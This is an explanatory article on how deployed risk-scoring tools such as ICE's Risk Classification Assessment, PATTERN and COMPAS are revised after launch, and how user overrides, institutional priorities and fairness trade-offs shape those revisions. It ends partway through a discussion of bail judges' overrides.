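# How user feedback and institutional priorities change deployed scoring tools

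## What a scoring tool is made of and how it gets changed

A scoring tool turns recorded facts about a person into a number, and the number into a recommendation. These tools help judges decide whom to release before trial, banks whom to lend to, welfare agencies whom to investigate, and employers whom to interview. They range from point sheets that a clerk could add up by hand to statistical models with hundreds of inputs. Many have a stated fairness goal, such as treating people of equal risk alike.

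The people who run scoring tools keep changing them after launch because the tool makes mistakes, its users dislike its advice, or the institution now wants something else from it. Any such change is an update, and it can move the tool closer to its fairness goal or further from it. The best documented case is the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used since 2012 to recommend detention or release. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, reconstructed its successive versions from records they obtained under freedom of information law.

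### Five layers

A hypothetical court uses a scoring tool when deciding whom to hold before trial. The tool's designers first chose an outcome to predict, a missed hearing within six months. They then picked four factors and gave each points: being under 25 (1 point), another pending charge (2), an earlier conviction (1) and a missed hearing in the past two years (3). The factors, their points and the method of adding them up make up the scoring rule. Cut-offs divide the total into risk levels: low (0 to 2), medium (3 or 4) and high (5 to 7). A decision table turns each level into a recommendation: release for low, release with supervision for medium and detention for high.

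A 22-year-old man appears in court with a charge pending and one earlier conviction. He has no steady job and has never missed a hearing. He scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which is medium, so the tool recommends release with supervision. Each row below changes only one layer, except that a new outcome also requires new points.

| Layer changed | The change | His score | His level | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
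| None | | 4 | Medium | Release with supervision |
| Outcome | Predict a new arrest; the points become 2 for age, 2 for a pending charge, 2 for a conviction, 1 for a missed hearing | 6 | High | Detain |
| Factors | Add 1 point for having no steady job | 5 | High | Detain |
| Points | A pending charge carries 3 points, up from 2 | 5 | High | Detain |
| Cut-offs | High starts at 4, down from 5 | 4 | High | Detain |
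| Decision table | Medium now leads to detention | 4 | Medium | Detain |

The man is the same in every row. The bottom row is the difficult one for anyone checking the tool, because the advice reverses while his score and risk level stay the same.

Real tools can be divided into the same components. Courts in several parts of the United States use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the project that supports the tool, lists three outcomes (missing court, a new arrest, a new violent arrest) and nine factors. Age counts towards the score for a new arrest but not for missing court, so the choice of outcome determines whether being young raises a defendant's score. The points for those two outcomes convert to scales of 1 to 6. Each locality has to write its own table matching scores to release conditions, so two cities could treat the same nine factors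 differently. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* combines the two scores in a grid to give a risk level from 1 to 5, and a flag for violence raises the level by one.

Choosing the outcome and the cut-offs involves judgments that more data will not settle. Courts care about crime but mostly record arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for minor ones like drug use, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. They also show that the cut-off depends on how much weight a court gives to preventing a crime and to avoiding a detention. If those weights are *b* and *c*, the court should detain people whose risk is at least *c*/*b*. A court that gives preventing a crime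 twice the weight of avoiding a detention should therefore detain people whose risk is 50% or higher. An official who weighs the two differently will want a different cut-off.

### Editing, recalibrating and retraining

The simplest update is an edit by hand, where somebody rewrites a point value, a cut-off or a cell of the decision table without needing any data. Recalibration uses data to adjust the overall level or spread of the predicted risks until they match observed outcomes, but keeps the factors and their relative weights. Retraining fits the model again on newer data and can change every weight. Medical statisticians divide updates slightly more finely. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, separates recalibration from revision (estimating the individual weights again) and extension (adding new factors). Retraining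 can involve either revision or extension.

One model illustrates how much these changes differ in practice. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* took an existing model that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery and updated it for Chinese patients in three ways. The first update changed only the intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of risk, from −2.465 to −3.119. This cuts every patient's predicted odds of complications roughly in half and keeps the patients in the same order. The second update also multiplied all eight weights by about 1.34, which spreads the predictions out without changing the order.

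Then they re-estimated every weight. The weight for open-chest surgery went from 0.497 to −0.917, so the surgery now lowered a patient's predicted risk instead of raising it, and the weight for chronic kidney disease grew tenfold. Individual patients' predicted risks can change a lot even when the model's overall ability to rank patients barely changes. Here, that ability went from 0.694 to 0.703 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

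Recalibration can also change decisions. If the cut-off stays the same, halving everyone's odds moves some people below it. Recalibration is still more conservative than re-estimating the weights. *Learning from drops*, a review of prediction models in cancer research, recommends recalibration when a model still ranks people well but gets the general level of risk wrong. Re-estimating the weights makes sense when the relationship between the factors and the outcome has changed.

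Points-based tools often combine statistical fitting with points set by hand. The US federal prison system estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending with a tool called PATTERN. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) explains that the tool's developers fitted a regression and converted the results into whole numbers. For men, the regression gave a coefficient of 0.07 for each step between six age bands, so the bands received 0, 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35 points. Refitting the regression produces new points, which an official can still overwrite by hand.

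### When the people change and the tool does not

A shift is a lasting change, caused by updates, in a tool's outputs for people whose circumstances are the same. The 22-year-old man who goes from supervised release to detention is an example. If the police start arresting more people who already have charges pending, the court's detention rate will rise, but this is not a shift because the tool still treats each defendant the same way. The two can look identical on a chart of monthly detention rates. Replay distinguishes them by running one fixed set of cases through every version of the tool.

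Fairness can also deteriorate in a tool that nobody has changed. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 surgical records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. They followed the models through 2023, using data on 1.7 million operations. They left one copy unchanged and updated another whenever its predictions drifted from actual outcomes across all patients. Over those years, women's share of cases rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%.

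Gaps in performance by race and sex changed in both copies. Where a gap was already changing, updating closed it in some cases and widened it in others. The updates were mild, mostly recalibration, and the procedure that triggered them did not analyze groups separately. So a change in a fairness measure does not establish that an update caused it, and a routine update can affect fairness even when that is not its purpose.

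### Three fairness goals

*Y* is 1 if a person would miss a hearing and 0 if not, *s* is the score, *r* is the best available estimate of the person's risk, and *d* is 1 if the tool recommends detention.

Equal treatment of equal risk means detaining people (*d* = 1) exactly when their risk *r* is at least *t*, with the same cut-off *t* in every group. Equal error rates require the false positive and false negative rates to be the same in every group. The false positive rate, P(*d* = 1 | *Y* = 0, group), is the share detained among people who would have come to court. The false negative rate, P(*d* = 0 | *Y* = 1, group), is the share not detained among people who would have stayed away. Calibration means that a given score *s* corresponds to the same risk in every group, so P(*Y* = 1 | *s*, group) = P(*Y* = 1 | *s*). COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, is not calibrated by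 sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that in Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men with that score.

The table applies the invented tool to two groups of 100 people. To simplify the arithmetic, it merges the low and medium levels and assumes that everyone in the merged level has a 20% risk of missing a hearing and everyone in the high level has a 60% risk.

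| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss a hearing | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Low or medium, released | 75, of whom 15 would miss (20%) | 50, of whom 10 would miss (20%) |
| High, detained | 25, of whom 15 would miss (60%) | 50, of whom 30 would miss (60%) |
| False positive rate | 10 of 70 (14%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| False negative rate | 15 of 30 (50%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The tool is calibrated and treats people with equal risk equally. Yet among people who would have turned up in court, members of group B are more than twice as likely to be jailed as members of group A. The court could lower group B's false positive rate to 14% by releasing about 29 of its 50 high-risk members. But it would then be releasing people in group B while detaining people in group A with the same risk, and group B's false negative rate would rise to about 68%, well above group A's.

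*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) notes that no predictor can satisfy both calibration between groups and equal false positive and false negative rates when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs and prediction is imperfect. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a closely related result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The public argument over COMPAS involved the same conflict. Journalists at ProPublica objected that Black defendants had a higher false positive rate than white defendants, and the developers replied that the tool's predictions came true about equally often for both groups.

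*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) partly resolves the conflict between calibration and equal error rates by requiring calibration of the score and equal error rates of the recommendation based on it. It shows that COMPAS could meet both requirements. But where risk is distributed differently across groups, equal error rates generally still rule out applying a single cut-off to the best estimate of risk.

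Corbett-Davies and Goel accept unequal error rates as the normal result of an accurate tool, and they rank equal treatment of equal risk above the other two goals. They also warn that calibration alone is a weak guarantee of fairness, because a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood can have calibrated scores and still refuse creditworthy people in high-risk neighbourhoods. An institution that never says which goal it has adopted can defend almost any update by pointing to whichever measure improved.

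### How users and institutions influence an update

An override is a user's final decision that differs from the tool's recommendation. A dissent is a recorded objection, whether or not it changes the decision. When judges keep overriding a tool, its managers have to decide whether the judges or the tool are at fault. If they blame the tool, they may move its points or cut-offs closer to what the judges were already doing. According to Evans and Koulish, ICE edited the RCA partly to reduce overrides and partly to follow enforcement priorities.

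Complaints can come from people who never use the tool. The National Institute of Justice reports that after public comment on PATTERN in 2019, the developers removed two factors that critics believed worsened racial disparities.

Past decisions influence a tool even when nobody complains or orders a change. If the invented court retrained its tool to predict which defendants judges detain, the tool would be trained to reproduce the judges' habits. Continuing to predict missed hearings would only partly solve this, because the court never finds out whether the people it detained would have come. Ratings have a similar effect in commercial recruiting software. Recruiters mark suggested candidates as good or bad matches, and the next version gives higher ranks to the kind of candidate they liked.

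Orders from management are the most direct way to change a scoring tool, and they can make it fairer or less fair. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) announced new PATTERN cut-offs at the Attorney General's direction, to reduce racial and ethnic disparities and let more prisoners earn time credits towards early release or transfer out of prison.

An update can also repair a fault, so change alone is not evidence of harm. In 2020 two outside consultants found that PATTERN's published scoring sheet gave 0, 2, 4 and 6 points for an item that should have given 0, 1, 2 and 3. They also found that the tool's code had counted each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed programme. When they corrected the data and refitted the model, 37 of 60 weights changed. The National Institute of Justice's review found that 10.9% of the men and 9.8% of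 the women then in custody had a different risk level under the new version. Among the men, 2,337 moved up across the line between low and medium risk and 2,793 moved down across it. Which side of that line prisoners are on affects how fast they can earn credits.

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) concluded that the corrected version neither worsened nor solved PATTERN's tendency to overpredict general reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white ones. It found, however, that changing the cut-offs reduced the tool's racial impact.

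## Changing the rule so that users override it less

The RCA began as a reform. In 2009 Dora Schriro reviewed the immigration detention system for ICE and recommended a tool to identify people who posed a serious risk to public safety. Koulish notes in *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* that ICE adapted its tool from the criminal justice system, where similar tools had reduced pretrial detention.

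Immigration detention is a civil measure, not a punishment. The US Supreme Court has accepted detention where it prevents people from absconding or endangering others. A tool that measured those two risks would give ICE a lawful basis for detaining some people and a reason to release the rest.

ICE wanted its scoring tool to give a standard recommendation so that its 24 field offices would make more similar decisions. Its director, John Morton, told Congress in 2013 that the tool would improve transparency and uniformity. ICE officials told the UN refugee agency that officers would screen for illness, pregnancy and other vulnerabilities, and would not detain vulnerable people unless a statute required it.

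The Obama administration also expected ICE officers to resist a more lenient policy. According to Koulish and Calvo's *The Human Factor* (2019), the administration conceived of the tool as a nudge, a default recommendation that officers could reject only by writing down an objection. A nudge of this kind depends on the default staying fixed while officers adjust to it, but in January 2014 ICE changed the default to bring it closer to officers' own decisions.

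### The 2012 rule

ICE piloted the tool in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and had extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013. An officer runs it soon after an arrest. The Office of Inspector General at DHS, ICE's parent department, found in its inspection report *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015) that officers ask each person as many as 178 questions, which adds 15 to 30 minutes to the interview.

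The officer first records any special vulnerability, such as a serious illness or sole responsibility for a child. The software then checks whether the law requires detention, as it does for people with certain convictions and for those in expedited removal, a fast deportation process without a hearing before a judge. The tool has much less influence on outcomes when detention is mandatory. Koulish studied 592 assessments from Baltimore in spring 2013. Among the people whose type of removal process he could identify, 63% were subject to mandatory detention.

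The rule then calculates two separate scores. One of them, the public safety score, counts criminal history. Evans and Koulish found that the 2012 rule gave a recent conviction 2 points if the offence was of low severity, 4 if moderate, 6 if high and 7 if highest, and gave most older convictions fewer points. It also added points for other convictions, open warrants for violent crimes and past violations of supervision, and 7 points for suspected gang membership.

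The 2012 rule was not a pure measure of risk either. It also gave 7 points to drunk driving and domestic violence, even for a charge without a conviction. Intentional homicide carried the same number, although ICE's own list put drunk driving and domestic violence at low severity. When the software recommended a security level for someone already in custody, it used the ordinary severity points for these two offences. Evans and Koulish infer that the designers knew the 7 points overstated the danger.

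The flight risk score could go below zero because community ties subtracted points. Having a US citizen spouse or child took off 2 points. Living with immediate family, staying at one address for six months or more, and having work authorization each took off 1. Having no stable address added 2 points, and a final removal order with no appeal pending added 5.

A public safety score of 0 to 4 was low, 5 to 11 medium and 12 or more high. For flight risk, −5 or lower was low, −4 to 1 medium and 2 or more high. A low flight risk rating therefore required several community ties, which few people had. In the Baltimore sample, the tool rated flight risk as low for 4.9% of people and high for 59.1%.

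The tool does not add the two scores together. It looks up the two levels in a decision table, which in 2012 read as follows for people whom the law did not require ICE to detain and who had no special vulnerability:

| | Low public safety risk | Medium public safety risk | High public safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low flight risk | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain, eligible for bond |
| Medium flight risk | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, eligible for bond |
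| High flight risk | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond |

People eligible for bond can leave custody by paying a sum of money. The tool suggested an amount by adding the two scores and multiplying the total by $1,000. In 2012, it recommended the harsher option, detention without bond, only for people whom the law required ICE to detain and people who had returned after a deportation. People held without bond must ask an immigration judge for release, if the law allows it, and may wait weeks for a hearing.

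"Supervisor decides" gives the supervisor no real recommendation to accept or reject. Three of the nine cells contained it from the start, and the tool also used it for most of the vulnerable people. If the law did not require detention, the tool recommended release for vulnerable people with two low scores and left the decision to the supervisor for nearly all the others.

An ICE supervisor makes the final decision in every case. The supervisor sees the risk levels and the recommendation on a summary screen, and can open the individual factors but does not have to. A supervisor who overrides a recommendation must give a written justification. When the tool leaves the decision to the supervisor, no justification is needed because there is no recommendation to override.

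### What supervisors did with it

At launch, ICE weakened the promise of uniformity by telling staff that the tool "does not replace local bond guidance and discretion". The early figures, which Evans and Koulish obtained from a February 2013 ICE briefing, show how far decisions departed from the tool's recommendations.

| | Tool's recommendation | Supervisor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 47% | 76% |
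| Detain with bond | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
| Supervisor decides | 20% | |

Supervisors were overriding the tool in 25% of cases. They were mostly harsher than the tool, but they also released far more people than it recommended releasing, partly because it left the decision to them in a fifth of all cases. In Baltimore, they detained 57.1% of the people in that group and released the rest. Koulish also found that supervisors overrode most of the tool's release recommendations, although there were only about five of these (0.8% of 592 assessments).

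Expedited removal caused the most overrides. Supervisors were correcting a real fault in the tool, which was recommending bond for people whom the law required ICE to detain. In August 2013 ICE fixed this by making the software recommend detention automatically in these cases.

Drunk driving was the next largest cause of overrides. In roughly 30% of cases involving a drunk-driving charge or conviction, supervisors changed a recommendation of detention with bond to detention without bond. No statute explained these changes. Some field offices automatically detained anyone with such a charge, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. The tool's formula would have suggested a $9,000 bond for someone with one drunk-driving charge and a flight risk score of 2.

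ICE had introduced the tool to make its offices more consistent, but it now conflicted with some offices' local policies. The briefing proposed checking that the tool scored drunk driving according to current ICE policy, and changing the points if necessary, rather than telling those offices to follow the tool.

Vulnerable people got less protection than officials had promised. The same briefing reported that 6.3% of people had at least one special vulnerability. Supervisors detained 63% of the vulnerable people whom the law did not require ICE to detain. ICE's training guide used a man with diabetes and kidney problems as its example of a serious physical illness, and the officer in the example recommended release. But the guide added that similar cases did not have to end the same way, and that each field office would influence the decision.

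### The January 2014 revision

ICE headquarters told its field offices in a memo that it had revised the tool to align it more closely "both with ICE priorities and with the actual Detain/Release decisions" that users were making. It expected supervisors to override the tool less often as a result. Headquarters also said the tool would put more emphasis on criminal records, so that fewer people would receive a low public safety score.

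The revision changed every layer of the tool from the points upwards. These are the main edits that Evans and Koulish found, with the points for offences referring to a conviction in the past five years:

| | 2012 rule | January 2014 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drug possession, except marijuana | Low severity, 2 points | Moderate severity, 4 points |
| Petty larceny | Moderate severity, 4 points | Low severity, 2 points |
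| Suspected gang membership | 7 points | 5 points |
| Lives with immediate family | −1 | −3 |
| Six months or more at one address | −1 | −3 |
| US citizen spouse or child | −2 | −3 |
| Public safety: low / medium / high | 0–4 / 5–11 / 12 or more | 0–3 / 4–8 / 9 or more |
| Flight risk: low / medium / high | −5 or lower / −4 to 1 / 2 or more | −2 or lower / −1 to 2 / 3 or more |
| Low public safety risk, medium flight risk | Supervisor decides | Release |
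| Low public safety risk, high flight risk | Detain, eligible for bond | Supervisor decides |
| High public safety risk, medium or high flight risk | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain without bond |

The revision was mostly harsher for people with a criminal record. Two traffic offences in the past five years add up to 4 points, which counted as low in 2012 and medium in 2014. A drunk-driving charge plus a recent conviction for a low-severity offence adds up to 9 points, which went from medium to high. If someone with that score was also a high flight risk, the recommendation changed from detention with bond to detention without bond. Supervisors in the strictest offices had already been doing this with drunk drivers.

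The 2014 rule was more lenient for people with family ties and no criminal record. For example, suppose a woman with no criminal history lives with her family, has been at the same address for years and has a citizen child, but has no work authorization. Under the 2012 rule, her flight risk score would have been −4, a medium risk, and the tool would have left her case to the supervisor. Under the 2014 rule, she would have scored −9 and the tool would have recommended release. ICE also stopped recommending automatic detention for vulnerable people who had returned after a deportation, and left their cases to supervisors unless their public safety risk was high.

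Some of the changes were less lenient than they look. Halving the points for petty larceny did not change the band of a person whose only record was one recent conviction for it. That person had 4 points in 2012, when 4 was low, and 2 points in 2014, when the low band ended at 3. The change did help a person who had one other misdemeanour, whose total fell from 5 points (medium) to 3 (low).

Evans and Koulish conclude that ICE was trying to reduce overrides in both directions, by having the tool recommend detention more often for people with criminal records and release more often for people with community ties and no criminal record. Its later revisions, in 2015 and 2017, followed enforcement policy more than users' habits.

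### One man under both versions

A man has a single conviction, from three years ago, for possessing a drug other than marijuana. He lives with his family, has been at the same address for over a year, has a child who is a US citizen and has work authorization. ICE seeks to deport him on grounds unrelated to the conviction; a removal charge based on the drug offence would have triggered mandatory detention under either version.

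In 2012 the conviction gave him 2 public safety points, which is low. His ties gave him −1 − 1 − 2 − 1 = −5 for flight risk, which is also low, and the tool recommended release. In 2014 the conviction gave him 4 points, which is medium. His ties gave him −3 − 3 − 3 − 1 = −10, but his flight risk was already low and could not go lower. The tool left the decision to the supervisor.

Running him through the edits separately shows which of them made the difference:

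| Version of the rule | Public safety | Flight risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 rule | 2, low | −5, low | Release |
| 2012 rule with only drug possession raised | 4, low | −5, low | Release |
| 2012 rule with only the public safety cut-offs lowered | 2, low | −5, low | Release |
| 2012 rule with both edits | 4, medium | −5, low | Supervisor decides |
| Full 2014 rule | 4, medium | −10, low | Supervisor decides |

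Neither edit alone changes anything for him, so an official who tested them one at a time on his case would have concluded that both were harmless. Because the tool keeps the two scores separate, five extra points for family ties cannot offset two extra points for criminal record.

He was close to a different result in 2012 too, because his flight risk score was one point below medium. The score adds 1 point for a documented history of drug use. If an officer had recorded one, his score would have risen to −4, and the 2012 rule would also have left his case to the supervisor. An additional tie, such as having a lawyer, would have cancelled the extra point.

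### Why fewer overrides need not mean more agreement

Suppose a supervisor reviews 100 men with this record and these ties. The supervisor thinks that anyone with a recent drug conviction belongs in custody, but makes an exception for 30 of them. Under the 2012 rule, the supervisor detains the other 70, and each detention is an override with a written reason. The supervisor detains the same 70 men under the 2014 rule, but the tool has made no recommendation, so ICE records no overrides and no reasons. The override rate for this group falls from 70% to zero, although the supervisor's opinion and decisions are the same.

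The override rate can also fall because the tool's rule is changed to match what users already decide. A supervisor who refused bond to the drunk driver with 9 points and a high flight risk was overriding the tool in 2013 but agreeing with it in 2014. In both examples, the rate changes only because the rule changed.

ICE nevertheless treated the override rate as a measure of success. It told the DHS Office of Inspector General that its changes of August 2013 and January 2014 had cut overrides from 21.9% to 7.6% of all decisions. The first figure covers July 2012 to December 2013, when supervisors overrode 49,861 of 228,095 decisions. The second covers January to August 2014.

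Those percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool made a recommendation. In the earlier period, it made no recommendation in 41,971 cases, or 18.4%. Users had nothing to override in those cases, and excluding them raises the earlier override rate to about 27%. The Inspector General's summary of ICE's reply gives no matching count for 2014, so nobody can make the same correction to the 7.6%.

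The case of the man with the drug conviction illustrates how the artefact works, but cases like his cannot explain much of the national fall. Koulish reports that the tool recommended release for only 1,558 of the 228,095 people. Even if supervisors had overridden all of those recommendations, that would account for only about 3% of all overrides.

People with a low public safety risk and a high flight risk probably mattered more, because the tool rated so many people as high flight risks. In 2013 it recommended detention with bond for them, so a supervisor overrode it by either releasing them or refusing bond. From January 2014 the tool left these cases to the supervisor, and neither decision counted as an override. The automatic recommendation for expedited removal must also have eliminated many overrides, and ICE had good reason to eliminate those.

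Users may have adjusted to the tool as well. Koulish and Calvo found that dissent had already fallen from about 30% to just over 15% in the year after the November 2012 election, before the January 2014 revision. ICE's starting figure of 21.9% is an average over that whole decline, so it probably overstates how often supervisors were overriding the tool just before the revision. On these numbers, the revision might account for roughly half of the fall that ICE reported, though the two measures are not identical and the change to expedited removal happened within the same year.

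### Decisions as evidence of risk

When a tool and its users disagree, the users may be right. ICE acknowledged that the RCA left out facts that bear on detention, including threats to national security, how long someone had held lawful status and whether conditions in the home country made deportation unlikely. A supervisor who knows these facts should sometimes override the tool, and ICE told the Inspector General that some overrides were expected and even desirable.

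This argument is a good defence of individual overrides, but a weaker one of doubling the points for drug possession, which the tool already counted. To justify that change as a correction, ICE would have needed some evidence that people with drug convictions absconded or committed new crimes more often than the 2012 rule implied.

Evans and Koulish found no such sign. They had asked for the data behind the choice of factors and weights and the evidence behind each change, but received nothing that showed where the tool's risk logic came from. They conclude that the 2014 edits were based on supervisors' decisions to detain people with criminal records, not on evidence that people the tool rated low risk committed crimes after release.

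Missing documents are limited evidence, since an agency can fail to find or release a file. But ICE's own description of its method supports the same conclusion. ICE told the Inspector General that it had compared the tool's recommendations with field offices' decisions for every crime category and flight risk factor, and had used the results to assess possible changes. That comparison can show where supervisors disagree with the tool, but not whether the supervisors or the tool are right.

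The Inspector General had already found that ICE did not evaluate how often people absconded after the tool recommended releasing them. When the inspectors asked for measures of the tool's accuracy, ICE gave them completion rates, recommendation rates, decision rates and override rates. The inspectors replied that these rates measured whether the recommendations "match the decisions officers would already make".

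ICE rejected part of the criticism. It said the tool's main goals were consistency, transparency and closer alignment of field decisions with agency policy, and that it had never intended the tool to predict things like an immigration judge's ruling. If those were the goals, a falling override rate is at least relevant. But a tool can match field offices' past decisions without making the offices consistent with one another, particularly when they had different policies on drunk driving. ICE was also not checking its scores against danger or flight, the Supreme Court's reasons for allowing civil detention.

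Better data would have been difficult to collect. ICE detained 91.4% of the people it assessed between July 2012 and December 2013, so it had few releases to learn from, and supervisors had selected the people released as suitable for release. ICE could still have counted how many of them missed a hearing or were arrested again.

The revision also changed what supervisors saw. The summary screen shows a risk level and a recommendation, but not how the cut-offs behind them have changed. In 2013, a supervisor who opened the file of the man with the drug conviction saw a low public safety risk. A year later, the same file showed a medium risk, and nothing on the screen showed that the new label came partly from supervisors' earlier decisions.

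## What users' disagreement with a score reveals

In 2014, ICE hoped to improve its tool by tuning it to its users' decisions. Whether such tuning helps depends on why users disagree with the tool. Some users override it because they know something it leaves out, and those overrides reveal an error in the tool. But a user may also accept the tool's estimate of the risk and be less willing to take that risk, or may dislike the policy the tool serves. Those overrides reveal a preference, and copying them into the rule does not make its risk estimates more accurate.

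A count of overrides mixes errors with preferences. Researchers have tried to separate them by looking at which cases users object to and, when outcome data are available, what happened to people afterwards.

### Objections in 1.4 million detention cases

Koulish and Calvo analysed 1.4 million RCA cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. They studied dissent, which was mostly supervisors' overrides.

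Koulish and Calvo compare how often users disagree with the tool's advice on people with a low public safety risk and on people with a high one. Users who object in low-risk cases usually want something harsher, while those who object in high-risk cases usually want something more lenient. Users who lean neither way should object about equally often in both, once the analysis accounts for other differences between the cases. Koulish and Calvo call a higher rate of dissent in low-risk cases "punitive bias".

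The raw gap between the two rates proves little, because low-risk cases might come from busier offices or more often involve a high flight risk. Koulish and Calvo therefore used an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a method economists developed to study pay gaps. It splits a gap into a part that recorded features explain and a part they don't explain.

The method fits one regression to the low-risk cases (*L*) and another to the high-risk cases (*H*). Each regression predicts dissent from a starting level *a* and a weight *b* on some feature of the case. If *y* is a group's average rate of dissent and *x* is its average value for the feature, then:

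*y*(*L*) = *a*(*L*) + *b*(*L*) × *x*(*L*)

*y*(*H*) = *a*(*H*) + *b*(*H*) × *x*(*H*)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives two parts:

Explained part = *b*(*H*) × [*x*(*L*) − *x*(*H*)]

Remainder = [*a*(*L*) − *a*(*H*)] + [*b*(*L*) − *b*(*H*)] × *x*(*L*)

Differences in recorded features explain part of the gap in disagreement between low-risk and high-risk cases. This part is the gap that would exist if users reacted to every case as they react to high-risk cases. The rest is the extra disagreement on low-risk cases compared with high-risk cases that have the same recorded features.

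For example, suppose users disagree with the score in 30% of low-risk cases and 10% of high-risk cases, a gap of 20 percentage points. The only recorded feature is flight risk, which is high in 60% of the low-risk cases and 20% of the high-risk ones. Among the high-risk cases, users disagree in 18% of those with a high flight risk and 8% of the others. If users disagreed at these same rates in the low-risk cases, they would disagree in 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 8 = 14% of them. The difference in flight risk therefore explains 4 points of the gap (14 − 10) and leaves 16 unexplained.

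Koulish and Calvo's analysis used the person's flight risk level, the number of cases of each kind in the office, the office's total caseload and the number of days to the nearest presidential election. It also allowed for each office's usual level of dissent. They ran it separately on version 2.3, which ICE used around the 2012 election and for about a year afterwards, and on version 6.3, which ICE used from May 2015 until the 2016 election.

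| | Version 2.3 | Version 6.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the analysis | 124,303 | 99,422 |
| Dissent on low-risk cases | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| Dissent on high-risk cases | 17.8% | 1.7% |
| Gap | 14.9 points | 18.6 points |
| Explained by recorded features | 10.2 points | 8.7 points |
| Unexplained | 4.7 points | 9.9 points |

Users objected less often to the later version, but the gap widened. The unexplained share of the gap grew from about a third to just over half, and Koulish and Calvo interpret this share as the users' punitive bias.

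### What the remainder can contain

That interpretation is plausible, but the remainder also includes everything the regression left out. The analysis has no features for the person's offence, health or immigration history, or for whether the law required detention. If a supervisor detains a low-risk person because of something in the file, that decision adds to the remainder even if the reason is good.

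Unbiased users might also find more to correct among low-risk cases. A low rating often means that the tool's data contain nothing against someone, and the data may be incomplete. A high rating usually rests on a recorded offence, which extra information is less likely to outweigh.

The gap also doesn't distinguish harsh objections from lenient ones. Under the 2012 rule, a supervisor who released someone with a low public safety risk but a high flight risk was dissenting leniently on a low-risk case. Some dissent on high-risk cases was harsh, since supervisors could refuse bond to people the tool rated as eligible for it.

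After the January 2014 revision, supervisors could refuse bond to many high-risk people without disagreeing with the tool. This may be one reason dissent on high-risk cases fell by 16 points between the two versions. Dissent on low-risk cases also fell, by 12 points, so the gap between the two rates grew only because the high-risk rate fell further. If punitive bias is measured by this gap, it can appear to increase because the agency has written users' harsher preferences into the rule.

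Koulish and Calvo acknowledge that the samples for the two versions are not directly comparable. ICE's edits had moved some people with minor records out of the low-risk group, so "low risk" covered a different mix of people in 2016 than in 2013.

Changes within a single version are better evidence, because the rule stays the same. Under version 6.3, overall dissent rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, whereas users who were getting used to the tool should have objected less over time. But caseloads rose too. An office's total caseload and the number of days left before the election had a correlation of −0.85, so a regression cannot easily separate the effect of politics from the effect of a busier office.

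The officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president on Monday, September 26, 2016, which provided a sharper test. Over the 44 days around the announcement, users dissented in 26% of 5,060 low-risk cases. The rate was 43.5% on the Tuesday after the endorsement and 53.1% on the Wednesday. With an average of about 115 such cases a day, chance would typically move the daily rate by about 4 points. The day of the week does not explain the jump either, since dissent under this version normally peaked on Thursdays.

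The people assessed on those two days are very unlikely to have been so much more dangerous than those assessed the week before. The size of the effect is less certain. In Koulish and Calvo's regression for the same period, average dissent on low-risk cases is 7.4%, which does not fit the 26%, so the two calculations may have used different sets of cases. In the regression, the endorsement accounts for 4.6 points of the gap. That estimate has a standard error of 2.3, so it only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

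In the abstract of the published version (2021), Koulish and Calvo make a stronger causal claim than in their 2019 working paper, that larger gaps in dissent "result in more punitive scoring updates." In the working paper, they treat most of the 19 versions as minor variants and group them into three periods, which leaves only two major revisions to explain. ICE's memo links the January 2014 revision to overrides, but the second, in February 2015, followed a change in enforcement policy. The wide gap under version 6.3 came after both revisions, so it cannot have caused either. The claim therefore depends more on documents about a single revision than on any statistical pattern.

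### Judges and the tool at the same release rate

The timing of users' disagreement with a score can suggest that politics influenced them, but establishing how often they were right requires data on outcomes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses outcomes to test bail judges' overrides in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States.

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 80 of 100 defendants and a judge releases 90. More of the judge's defendants will probably miss a hearing or be arrested again, simply because more of them are free. Angelova and colleagues remove this difference by moving the tool's cut-off until it would also release 90. They then compare the share of released defendants who commit misconduct:

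Effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

If the result is zero, the judge ranks defendants about as well as the tool and overrides it because the judge prefers to release more people. The judge predicts misconduct better than the tool if the result is negative and worse if it is positive.

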